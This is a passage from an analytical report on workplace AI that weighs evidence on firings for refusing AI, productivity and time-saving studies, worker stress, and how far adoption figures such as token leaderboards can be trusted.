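The company did try to train people first. On Mondays, all staff, including sales and marketing, could work only on AI projects, and the company paid for tools and classes. Vaughan put the cost at 20% of payroll. *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026) describes a year of training but quotes Vaughan as saying "an entire quarter". A quarter has about 13 Mondays, which isn't long for someone to change how they do a job.

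Vaughan said the technical staff resisted most and focused on what AI couldn't do. They may well have been right in 2023, when models were far weaker than today's. An engineer at IgniteTech could apparently be marked as resistant for explaining where AI doesn't help, which would count as good judgement under Amazon's October memo.

In August 2025, Vaughan said he would replace staff again but did "not recommend that at all" to others. In June 2026, he told a Fortune conference that, given another chance, he "would have started with that first", meaning the replacements.

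Lichtenberg also mentioned a third, unnamed employer. Joshua Wöhle, whose company Mindstone sells AI training to companies, said one client had ordered employees to spend every Friday on AI retraining and invited them to leave if they didn't report back on any of their work. Wöhle didn't say whether anyone had left.

### Firings with other causes

Several cases that resemble firings for refusing AI are about something else. In the lawsuit over Meta's layoffs of nearly 8,000 people, for example, the employees object to the alleged use of token counts against people on leave and do not claim a right to refuse AI.

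In September 2026 Sutherland Healthcare Solutions fired Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, an employee of more than ten years, after she objected to monitoring software that photographs remote workers through their webcams every three minutes. She has lupus, and her doctor had written that the monitoring was making it worse. Cybernews' *She lost her job for refusing to be monitored by AI* (2026) reports that the company let her choose between accepting the software and working from the office, a six-hour daily round trip. The AI she refused was used to monitor her rather than to help her do her job.

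Other companies have named AI as a reason for general job cuts. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike cut 500 people in May 2025, about 5% of its staff, and the freelance marketplace Fiverr cut roughly 250 that September, about 30%, according to IBTimes UK's *10 CEOs Who Admitted They're Replacing Workers with AI in 2026*. Such cuts can include people who use AI enthusiastically, so they belong to the debate about whether AI replaces workers. Headlines can easily confuse that debate with the question of whether employers punish people for not using AI.

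### Employees who refused and kept their jobs

At least two American employees have openly refused to use AI at work and received permission not to use it. In June 2026 Erin Maus, a software engineer at an entertainment technology company in North Carolina, obtained an exemption by arguing that the ethical and environmental effects of AI conflicted with her Unitarian Universalist beliefs. She now writes code by hand. David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky and a Humanist, later obtained an exemption too. The university found that his working without AI would not unduly burden his department.

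Both relied on protection for religious belief. Title VII, the part of American civil rights law that covers discrimination at work, requires employers to reasonably accommodate a sincerely held religious belief that conflicts with a job requirement. National Law Review's *When Use of Artificial Intelligence Conflicts With Employees’ Sincerely Held Religious Beliefs* (2026) explains that employees need to show little to establish that a belief is sincere, as courts confirmed in disputes over pandemic vaccination rules. Durman's case suggests that the belief doesn't have to involve a god.

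The exemption wouldn't cover an engineer like Dina, who objected that Kiro's code needed too much fixing, because a poor opinion of a tool isn't a religious belief. An employer might also claim that an exemption was an undue burden if a whole team's deadlines were based on using AI. No such dispute over AI had reached the courts when the article appeared, so it was unclear how judges would treat a refusal.

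### What executives say they plan to do

The AI company Writer, whose chief executive, May Habib, defended tokenmaxxing, reported in a press release that 60% of executives plan to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI. The figure comes from a survey run with the help of a research firm, Workplace Intelligence, between December 2025 and January 2026. The survey covered 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 other employees in the United States and several European countries, at organisations with at least 100 staff.

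In the release's headline, this figure becomes "60% of Companies", but the survey counted executives, several of whom could work for the same company. "Can't or won't" also combines two groups that an employer might treat differently. A company might retrain someone who can't use AI and dismiss someone who won't, or do the reverse if the person who won't is its best engineer.

Planning to dismiss people is also easier than doing it, and the release doesn't give the number of executives who had already laid anyone off for this reason. Writer sells AI, so it benefits if companies believe their rivals are getting tough, although Habib said in the same release that layoffs "are not a viable AI strategy".

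A survey by the consultancy KPMG gives reason to doubt Writer's figures on layoffs. In Writer's sample, 69% of executives said their company was already making layoffs because of AI. KPMG asked chief executives of large American companies a similar question at about the same time, and only 9% planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, while 55% expected to hire more, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026).

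The two questions differ, since a company can lay off some people, hire others and end the year larger. IgniteTech, for example, replaced people without setting out to shrink. But that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 69% and 9%. Differences in the kinds of executives and companies sampled probably account for some of it.

Executives' reports of career warnings are more believable than their plans for dismissals, because they have already given the warnings. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Refusing AI at work could put your job at risk* quotes the full report on Writer's survey, in which 77% of executives said they had warned employees who refuse to become proficient with AI that they wouldn't be considered for promotions, raises or leadership roles. This matches the rules at Accenture and in Amazon's supply chain unit. The sample excludes companies that don't permit generative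 AI, so the share among all employers must be lower.

### How common the firings are

If employers generally carried out the plans in Writer's survey, the effect would be impossible to miss. Gallup, the polling company, surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026, and Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports that half of them used AI in their job at least a few times a year. The other half used it less than that or never. If 60% of employers dismissed everyone in that second group, about 30% of American workers would lose their jobs:

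0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Nothing close to that has happened. The calculation is deliberately crude, because Gallup's sample includes many people, such as roofers, whose work involves no suitable AI tool, and employers have no reason to fire them for not using one. Only 41% of the employees said their organisation had integrated AI to improve how it works. The employers of the other 59% are unlikely to punish anyone for not using AI, though some of those employees may not know what their organisation has introduced.

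Many people avoid the AI tools their employers provide without apparent harm. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the 54% figure in the survey Futurism had covered refers to workers who had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days. The survey reached 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, and Fortune (2026) names its sponsor as WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. Someone who skips a tool once isn't necessarily refusing to use it, and their boss may never find out. These people still had jobs when they answered, but the survey could not reach anyone already dismissed for avoiding the tools.

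IBM says its survey of more than 2,000 chief executives found that three-quarters of their workforce still doesn't regularly use AI. IBM sells AI, so it has an interest in showing how much adoption remains to be done. If the figure held at their company, a chief executive who dismissed everyone who doesn't regularly use AI would keep only a quarter of the staff. Vaughan came close to doing that, which is one reason his case attracted so much attention.

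The public record probably misses some firings. An employer can attribute a non-adopter's departure to poor performance, and the employee may never learn how much their AI use counted. Many American workers have also agreed to take disputes to arbitration, which is confidential, so evidence from their cases may never reach the public. But Armstrong and Vaughan talked freely about their decisions, and journalists were eager to report them. If many other chief executives had made similar decisions, more of them would probably be known by now. ITPro's *Punishing workers for refusing to use AI is a terrible idea* called the two cases "extreme and exceptions to the norm". It gave no count, but the later evidence doesn't contradict it.

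Futurism's statement that some employers have fired people for refusing AI is therefore true, but only of very few employers. IgniteTech is one, according to its chief executive. Coinbase is a weaker example, because the engineers it fired may only have missed a deadline. Both cases happened well before the Amazon story, and neither supports the claim that Amazon's employees were padding their scores to avoid being fired. At companies that track AI use, employees who don't adopt it are much more likely to miss a promotion than to lose their jobs.

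## Does AI add stress without saving time?

Wilkins also wrote in Futurism that AI adds stress and saves no time on productive tasks. If that were true of most workers, employers would have little reason to push the tools. The complaint contains three claims, each of which can be true without the others: AI doesn't make tasks quicker, workers don't keep the time it saves, and work becomes more stressful. A programmer could finish every task sooner, be given more tasks as a result, and go home more tired than before.

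Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. With AI, an employee produces a draft in 35 minutes and then spends 15 minutes checking it:

60 − (35 + 15) = 10 minutes saved

AI saves ten minutes on each report, so someone who writes eight a day gains 80 minutes. If their manager then asks for ten reports, the work takes 500 minutes, 20 more than the old eight-hour day. A manager who has heard only about the 35 minutes might ask for 13, which would take almost eleven hours.

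The employee may also misjudge the time saved. Someone who remembers the 35 minutes but forgets the checking will report a gain of 25 minutes, and so will someone who leaves the checking to a colleague. Most surveys of AI at work ask people how much time they feel they have saved. Trials and company records measure time or output instead, and their results can be very different.

### How much faster programmers work

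The most detailed recent measurements come from programming, where companies keep a record of every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. The developers used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, and by the end of the study Anthropic had released its Opus 4.6 model.

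The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month. They put the gain associated with AI at about 46%. Pull requests rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew further as they used it more.

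The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods compared each new user only with people who had not yet started. They gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit AI spending. In the company's code from before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

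People can produce more in a month by working longer, not just by working faster. These developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. But the extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. Pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. AI probably saved these developers some time.

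*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found a smaller gain from newer tools at Microsoft. It covers engineers' use of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers start by typing commands, between January and April 2026. Engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers would otherwise have expected (95% interval, 14.5% to 33.7%). These engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% is on top of any gain from those.

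The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped the study. As a useful check, they tested for a gain as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, and found none. Their figures for heavy use deserve more caution. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them, but a busy week of coding could explain both the output and the use, as with Amazon's correlation.

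Neither study timed anyone doing a task, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did so in a trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), and the programmers had greatly overestimated how much the tools would speed them up. People who say AI saves no time still cite this result, but it describes tools from early 2025, such as Cursor Pro.

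METR started a second trial in August 2025, when newer agents such as Claude Code and Codex were in wide use. METR (2026) reported in February that the trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits finished 4% faster. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

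METR considers even these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which suggests that the tools had improved. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off.

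Programmers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made them three times as fast at the median and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. At three times the speed, a 60-minute task takes 20 minutes, compared with about 49 minutes at the trial's 18% saving. The survey covered different people and newer tools, so exaggeration may account for only part of the gap. METR's staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

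Studies also disagree because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review by Wittig and Mailach published in November 2026, counted 187 measures of developers' productivity and related outcomes, while a single study typically uses five. The review concluded that AI coding assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

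### How much time other workers think they save

Outside programming, most of the evidence comes from surveys. Two of the most recent are from organizations with no AI product to promote: the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) and *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Three others are from companies with a commercial interest: the consulting firm Section (in a survey covered by Futurism), the business software company Workday, and the consultancy BCG, which published *AI at Work* (2026). All five surveys rely on people's own estimates.

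| Survey | Who answered | When | Time they thought AI saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | American workers who had used AI at work in the past week | March 2026 | 86% saved some time, 10% saved none, 3% needed more time |
| Epoch AI | 1,106 employed American adults | July 2026 | Less time on 37% of tasks where AI helped with part, and on 53% where it did most or all |
| Section | 5,000 knowledge workers at companies with at least 1,000 staff in the US, UK and Canada | Published in 2026 | 40% of non-managers saved none |
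| Workday | 3,200 active AI users at companies with revenue of $100 million or more | November 2025 | 85% saved one to seven hours a week |
| BCG | 8,989 regular AI users | Published in 2026 | 52% saved at least eight hours a week |

The Census result seems to conflict with Futurism's claim. Only 13% of recent users said AI had saved them no time or had made their work take longer. But most savings were small. A quarter of recent users saved less than an hour in the week, and another 31% saved one to two hours.

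A survey by three economists gives a similar picture. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask a representative sample of American workers each quarter how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and the time saved came to 2.2% of all working hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Since people who don't use AI count as saving nothing, the average user saved more than that:

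0.022 ÷ 0.392 ≈ 5.6% of working time

In a 40-hour week that is about two and a quarter hours, assuming that AI users work roughly as many hours as everyone else.

More than half of BCG's respondents said they saved at least eight hours a week, whereas only 15% of the recent users in the Census survey saved more than four. BCG surveyed only regular users, but that can't fully explain the gap. About a third of the Census Bureau's recent users had used AI every day, and even if everyone who saved more than four hours was among them, they would make up only about 44% of those daily users. BCG surveyed office workers, who may have more work that suits AI. BCG also sells companies advice on AI, which they are more likely to buy if they believe AI saves a lot of time.

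Section found much less enthusiasm among ordinary staff. But it trains companies to use AI, so it can also profit from bad news, because training may look like the answer if AI helps executives and not their employees. SmarterX's *New Data Shows a Huge Gap Between Executives and Employees* describes the 40% as people who save no time when using AI. The published summaries don't show how often these people used it, and their frequency of use could explain much of the difference from the Census figure.

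The Section and BCG surveys both found that senior people reported saving more time with AI than other workers did. In Section's survey, nearly 80% of top executives said AI saved them at least four hours a week, while only a little over 30% of employees said it saved them more than two, according to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of personnel. In BCG's, 60% of leaders reported saving eight hours or more, against 42% of frontline employees. The pattern persisted in December 2026, when *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported that most ordinary workers disagreed with their bosses about whether AI had shortened the working day.

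Executives may really save more time, because they spend much of the day reading and writing documents and can often choose when to use AI. They can also pass an AI draft to someone else to check. But an executive who has approved a large AI budget may also be inclined to see the benefits. None of these surveys timed anyone at work, so they can't show how much each explanation matters.

Workers told Epoch AI that about one in six of the tasks they did with AI now took longer than before. Epoch AI points out that the tools may not always be at fault, since people might be doing more of a task or doing it better. But someone whose job consists mostly of such tasks could honestly say that AI saves them no time.

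### Time spent checking

According to Workday, 37% of the time AI saves is lost to correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor output, a figure Human Resources Director cited in its article on Amazon. For the report that takes 35 minutes to draft instead of 60, that would mean a little over nine minutes of rework and a net saving of almost 16 minutes. The figure therefore implies that AI saves time on average, although Workday's own headline presents it as a loss.

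Only 14% of Workday's respondents said they consistently come out ahead, Quartz reports. That is consistent with the average, because someone who gains two hours on Monday and loses half an hour on Tuesday still finishes the week with more time. The figures come from people's recollections, which Hanover Research collected in November 2025, according to Particle.news' *Workday Survey Finds Rework Erases Nearly 40% of AI Time Savings*. Workday (2026) blames part of the rework on "generic tools", but it sells specialised business software and so has an interest in that diagnosis.

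By July 2026, when Epoch AI ran its survey, people were using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and reworking or redoing 5% almost entirely. This could mean the tools had improved, but people also make few edits when they don't check carefully. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved.

Checking AI code can be slow. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, a study of software professionals published in September 2026, described code that looked right but contained subtle mistakes, and that took longer to review than the feature would have taken to write from scratch. Amazon engineers made the same complaint to the Guardian, so the problem is not limited to Amazon or its coding tool.

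At the company with the doubling target, colleagues had to absorb much of this work. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the pool of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, although the typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month.

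In the report's example, this is like cutting the 15 minutes of checking to five. That doubles the time saved from 10 minutes to 20, but whether the other ten minutes of checking were needed becomes clear only if someone later finds a mistake. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers had to undo, which is reassuring. They note that this measure misses outages and hard-to-maintain code, and such problems can take more than a few months to appear.

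### Who keeps the saved time

A worker can use saved time to rest, go home earlier, do a better job or take on something else. The largest study of this question, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can easily help with, including teaching, accounting, journalism and software development.

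Two years after ChatGPT launched, workers who used chatbots had neither shorter recorded hours nor higher pay than comparable workers who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even workers who used chatbots daily, or who said the tools made them much more productive, showed no difference in hours or pay.

The survey answers suggest why. About 85% of users said they used the saved time for other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. About 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated the average saving at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Workers can easily fill that hour with other tasks, and an employer may not notice the saving when setting pay.

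The study covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, mostly ChatGPT, which could do much less than the agents people now use. It shows that these early chatbots didn't shorten the official working week. But its records may miss unpaid evening work, so it can't show whether people worked more than their official hours.

By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which draws on a Korean survey, reports that AI cut working time by 3.8% and that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. The time a worker saved had almost no correlation with any change in their output. If that is right, their employers may not have noticed the savings. Korean and Danish workplaces may differ in how much slack employees can take, but the surveys also asked different questions in different years.

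A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that workers can keep some of the time AI saves them. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues randomly chose which of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms would get Microsoft's Copilot assistant in their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks they did.

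The firms offered Copilot, an early tool, without announcing a target of doubled output. At the company that did set that target, most of the gain went into extra output, and the developers' working days did not get shorter. The extra output also came with higher computing costs, as the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Another study matched Americans' time-use diaries with how exposed their occupations were to AI. People in more exposed jobs worked longer and had less leisure after ChatGPT appeared, according to Briefly's *AI eats leisure time, makes employees work more, study finds*. The diaries end in 2023 and don't record whether the person used AI, so other changes to office jobs in those years, such as changes in remote work, could explain the result. The finding fits with later reports of growing workloads, including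 a global survey that Tilo (2026) covered in October in *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds*. It is weaker than the evidence from Denmark or the Copilot trial.

### Whether work becomes more stressful

*AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026), a Finnish study, provides the clearest estimate of how AI use affects stress. It used survey data to match workers who used AI with similar workers who didn't. AI use raised the probability of reporting stress by 4.4 percentage points, or 25.6% relative to the baseline, which implies a rise from about 17% to almost 22%.

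Dang and Huynh trace the increase in stress to unpaid work and more intense absorption in the job. They found no effect on job insecurity, so fear of being replaced doesn't seem to explain it. The increase was concentrated among men, people who don't supervise others, union members and employees of medium-sized workplaces. Managers who don't experience this stress may underestimate it.

Matching can account only for differences that the survey recorded. People with too much to do may be more likely to try AI. If so, they would have been more stressed than their colleagues anyway, and a comparison that doesn't measure their earlier workload would wrongly attribute that stress to AI. The increase in unpaid work could come from the same overload. The estimate is good evidence that stress and AI use are correlated, but weaker evidence that AI causes the stress.

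Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* describes a study that shows how AI could add stress. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed people at the office two days a week and conducted about 40 interviews. Counts writes in the university's account that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more of the day, "often without being asked to".

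Part of the extra work came from people taking on tasks that others used to do. Product managers started writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Many found this empowering, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*, but engineers then had to review the code their colleagues had generated with AI. Employees also used AI during lunch, in meetings and in the evening. Writing a prompt takes only a moment, so it may not have felt like working through a break.

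Running several tasks at once was also tiring. Employees wrote code by hand while an AI tool produced an alternative version, or kept several agents going in parallel. According to an extract from the researchers' article on FlowingData (2026), having a "partner" gave them a sense of momentum, but they continually switched attention and checked output. Many told the researchers that they were doing more and felt more pressure than before they used AI.

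Ranganathan and Ye's study shows how people end up with more work, but it can't measure how much AI contributed. They studied one company and had no comparable group without AI, so a busy year or a new product could account for some of the change. Their warnings about burnout are predictions of what may happen if this pace continues. Work also intensified in ActivTrak's logs, which cover far more workers.

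Later evidence is mixed. Participants in *Technostress in the Age of AI* described frustration, fatigue and anxiety, and one said their bosses now expected everything faster and gave them more work to do in less time. This is the problem that arises when a manager counts the time AI saves on drafting but not the time workers spend checking the output. Other participants reported no such difficulty, and some said AI had made their work easier.

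In November, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) published questionnaire answers from 44 software practitioners at nine organisations in *The Illusion of Relief*. The practitioners said AI saved them time, but they also spent effort explaining the context to it, writing prompts and correcting the results. Dasanayake and colleagues concluded that mental work had shifted towards oversight but that they couldn't tell whether the total had gone up or down, which is a sensible conclusion from such a small sample.

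The Section survey found that nearly 70% of non-managers felt anxious about AI, while over 70% of top executives were excited about it. These figures are of limited use here because Futurism's claim concerned stress from using AI at work. An employee can be anxious about AI because of the news, or because they expect to lose their job, even if their workday is no more stressful than before. Among these studies, only the Finnish one measured something close to stress from using AI at work and allowed a comparison with non-users.

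### Whether compulsion makes the difference

Wilkins wrote about people who have to use AI, while most of the research covers people who chose to. This difference could matter a great deal, because a mandate may waste people's time on tasks AI does badly. It might also help by getting people to try a tool they had wrongly dismissed.

Cao Xinyu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and three colleagues came closest to testing compulsion. They worked with a large online education company in China whose sales staff could use an AI tool to match prospective students with teachers for trial classes. When use was optional, the staff used it for only 20% of prospects. In a three-week experiment involving 171 people, the researchers required one group to use the tool, barred a second from using it and let a third choose, according to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*.

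The tool did about as well as the staff at turning prospects into customers, with much less manual effort. Employees required to use it were more likely to continue after the experiment ended, especially if their own sales had improved. Cao thinks they had underestimated the tool and changed their minds when they saw their results. This supports Luria's point about habits and shows that a short mandate doesn't have to end in resentment.

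But the tool did one narrow task and the requirement lasted three weeks, which is quite different from an open-ended demand to use AI throughout a job, with a ranking attached. The researchers measured sales and later use, but there is no measure of stress or working hours in the university's account. Cao also warned that employees may resist more if they feel pressured without understanding the reason.

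The study of the company with the doubling target covers a real mandate over a much longer period, but it can't separate the mandate's effect from that of the AI tools. The mandate applied to everyone on the same date, so He and colleagues had no comparison group. Output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target and rose only as individual developers began using AI. The mandate may have persuaded many of them to start. It may also have encouraged them to work in the evening, but the tools could have led to evening work without any target.

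Ranganathan and Ye's findings suggest that AI can intensify a job even when nobody is required to use it. The company they studied paid for AI subscriptions but left their use optional, and employees still took on more work. In Denmark, chatbot users reported larger time savings and greater job satisfaction at workplaces that encouraged use than at those that took no initiative. However, encouragement is much milder than a quota, and those employers may have differed in other ways.

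No study in this literature isolates the effect of requiring AI use on workers' stress, or on how much of the saved time they keep. He and colleagues cite earlier interviews that describe a "productivity pressure paradox", in which managers raise their expectations without giving staff time to learn the tools, and so undermine the gains they want. Amazon could help to isolate the effect of a mandate by running a randomised trial of usage targets that also recorded hours and stress and gave every team the same deadlines. If deadlines differed, researchers couldn't tell whether the mandate or the tighter deadlines caused any extra stress or lost time.

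## How far can figures for AI adoption at work be trusted?

Employers use AI adoption figures to judge whether a mandate is working, and investors use them to estimate companies' future demand for AI. Employees who run pointless tasks to climb a ranking make the figures less useful to both groups. Some figures are affected far more than others because adoption differs from usage intensity, a distinction Telepolis pointed out.

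### Counting people and counting tokens

Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, and its logs show that 820 of them used AI in a given week. The company reports 82% and believes it has met an 80% target like Amazon's. But 150 of the 820 only ran a dummy task so that they would count as users. Useful adoption is then:

(820 − 150) ÷ 1,000 = 67%

An error of 15 points is serious because it makes a missed target look met. But the error is limited, because each developer counts only once, however many dummy tasks they run.

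Token totals have no such ceiling. If the 670 genuine users each use 10 million tokens a week, they use 6.7 billion in total. One colleague running agents on nonsense could match that alone, which would double the company's token count but raise its adoption share by a tenth of a percentage point at most. The OpenAI engineer who reached 210 billion tokens in a week used about 30 times as much as all 670 users combined.

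An employee can inflate the share of weekly AI users only by using AI in a week when they otherwise wouldn't have. Kirorank may therefore have inflated Amazon's token count without much effect on its figure for weekly users.

Hidden use makes the figures too low. When a developer uses a free chatbot or a personal account, the company's AI logs don't record it. If 60 of the 180 apparently inactive developers did this for real work, useful adoption would be 73%, still well below 82%. The two errors cancel out only if there are as many hidden users as people running dummy tasks, and a company that knows neither number can't tell whether they do.

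### What company logs record

In early 2026, Amazon's retail division tracked monthly active users, weekly deployments per engineer, net promoter scores (how willing users are to recommend a tool) and a measure called "Value Deriving Event", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2100 retail engineering teams* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. The last measure counts how often engineers generate output or give feedback with AI tools. On that description, an engineer who generates code, rates it as useless and discards it could still add to the count.

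Monthly active users is a less demanding measure than Amazon's weekly target, because someone who opens the tool once a month counts the same as someone who uses it every day.

Meta's Claudeonomics ranking measured tokens. Its total of 60 trillion in 30 days comes to about 700 million for each of the company's roughly 85,000 workers, or a ninth of Wikipedia per person. People don't read or write on that scale, but agents can. The average is also misleading, because a very small group could have produced the whole total. At the pace of the OpenAI engineer, 67 people would have been enough:

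210 billion × 30 ÷ 7 = 900 billion tokens per person in 30 days

60 trillion ÷ 900 billion ≈ 67 people

Nobody has suggested this happened at Meta, but a company can't tell from a token total how many of its staff use AI. A high rank is also a poor guide to enthusiasm. Roytburg reports that Andrew Bosworth, who wanted no limit on his best engineer's token spending, wasn't among the top 250 users.

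Disney's dashboard tracked both requests and tokens. The user who called on Claude 460,000 times in nine days averaged one request every 1.7 seconds, day and night, so a program must have sent most of them. The request count can't show whether that program was doing useful work, such as sorting a huge archive that would have taken a team months, or was stuck in a loop.

The engineering analytics company Jellyfish found that the heaviest AI users consumed about ten times as many tokens as average for only twice the gain in productivity, according to *Kako praćenje učinkovitosti korištenja AI-ja učiniti besmislenim?* ("How to make tracking the efficiency of AI use meaningless"), an article on the Croatian technology site Bug.

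Heavy use could still be worth paying for. Suppose an engineer costs $15,000 a month, the average user spends $100 on tokens and produces 10% more, and a heavy user spends $1,000 and produces 20% more. The second 10% is worth about $1,500 and costs an extra $900, so the employer gains about $600. If the same gains cost $200 and $2,000, the employer would spend an extra $1,800 and lose about $300. Jellyfish's ratio alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a company should discourage its heaviest users, but it does show that doubling a company's token count is unlikely to double the benefit. The comparison is also weak for the same reason as Amazon's correlation, because heavy users may have been more productive anyway.

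Uber spent its 2026 budget in four months, three times as fast as planned. The budget was for certain AI coding tools, according to the Miami Herald. Mint reports that Uber's chief operating officer thought the cost was getting "harder to justify". Mint also lists Uber among the companies that had internal leaderboards, so padding may have contributed, but useful work also costs money and the forecast may simply have been too low. None of these accounts separates the causes.

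Uber then introduced monthly limits on some programming tools, according to Antipov (2026), in *Соревновались, кто сожжёт больше токенов, — победил бухгалтер* ("They competed to burn the most tokens, and the accountant won"). Walmart also set limits for its various AI services. Antipov calls the new attitude "tokenminning", or trying to use as few tokens as possible. This also makes adoption harder to measure, because limits can reduce token use even when as many people as before find AI helpful. A company that compared its token use in March and September might conclude that staff had lost interest.

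### Asking workers and executives

Surveys avoid the problem of padding almost entirely, since employees aren't rewarded for telling a pollster that they use AI. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports Gallup's finding that 52% of American employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026. Only 30% used it a few times a week or more, and 15% used it daily. The same survey therefore supports saying that most employees use AI or that about one in seven do, depending on whether "use" means any use or daily use.

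Staff surveys can also pick up use that an employer never sees. In a survey of small-business workers by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the pollster Ipsos, 19% said employees exploring tools on their own had mostly driven adoption at their organisation, while 11% said guidance from the organisation had, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. Some of those employees may be using tools their employer doesn't pay for and can't log.

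Workers are a less reliable source on what their employer is doing. In Gallup's survey, 47% said their organisation had integrated AI tools, but one in five didn't know whether it had.

People may also adjust their answers to make a good impression, which researchers call social desirability bias. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) suggests that this bias has probably changed direction. When companies were worried about chatbot security, employees had a reason to keep quiet about using chatbots. Now senior leaders may feel they should report AI use as evidence of efficiency. Allen doesn't estimate the size of the effect and calls for more research.

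A high AI adoption rate can coexist with light use and little reported effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms were using AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The survey came out in February 2026, so use has probably grown since.

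Allen cites a related American survey in which 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen considers this a good upper limit on how many people have access to AI at work, but people with access may not use it.

Some of the highest figures come from samples that don't represent businesses in general. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that 36% of respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Under the survey's measure, a multinational would count as an adopter even if only one marketing team used AI.

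Goldman Sachs found an AI adoption rate of 86% among 2,473 small-business owners in the United States, but all of them were alumni of its own programme for entrepreneurs. People who seek out such a programme may well be keener than average to try new tools. Even among them, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

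### The Census Bureau's changing question

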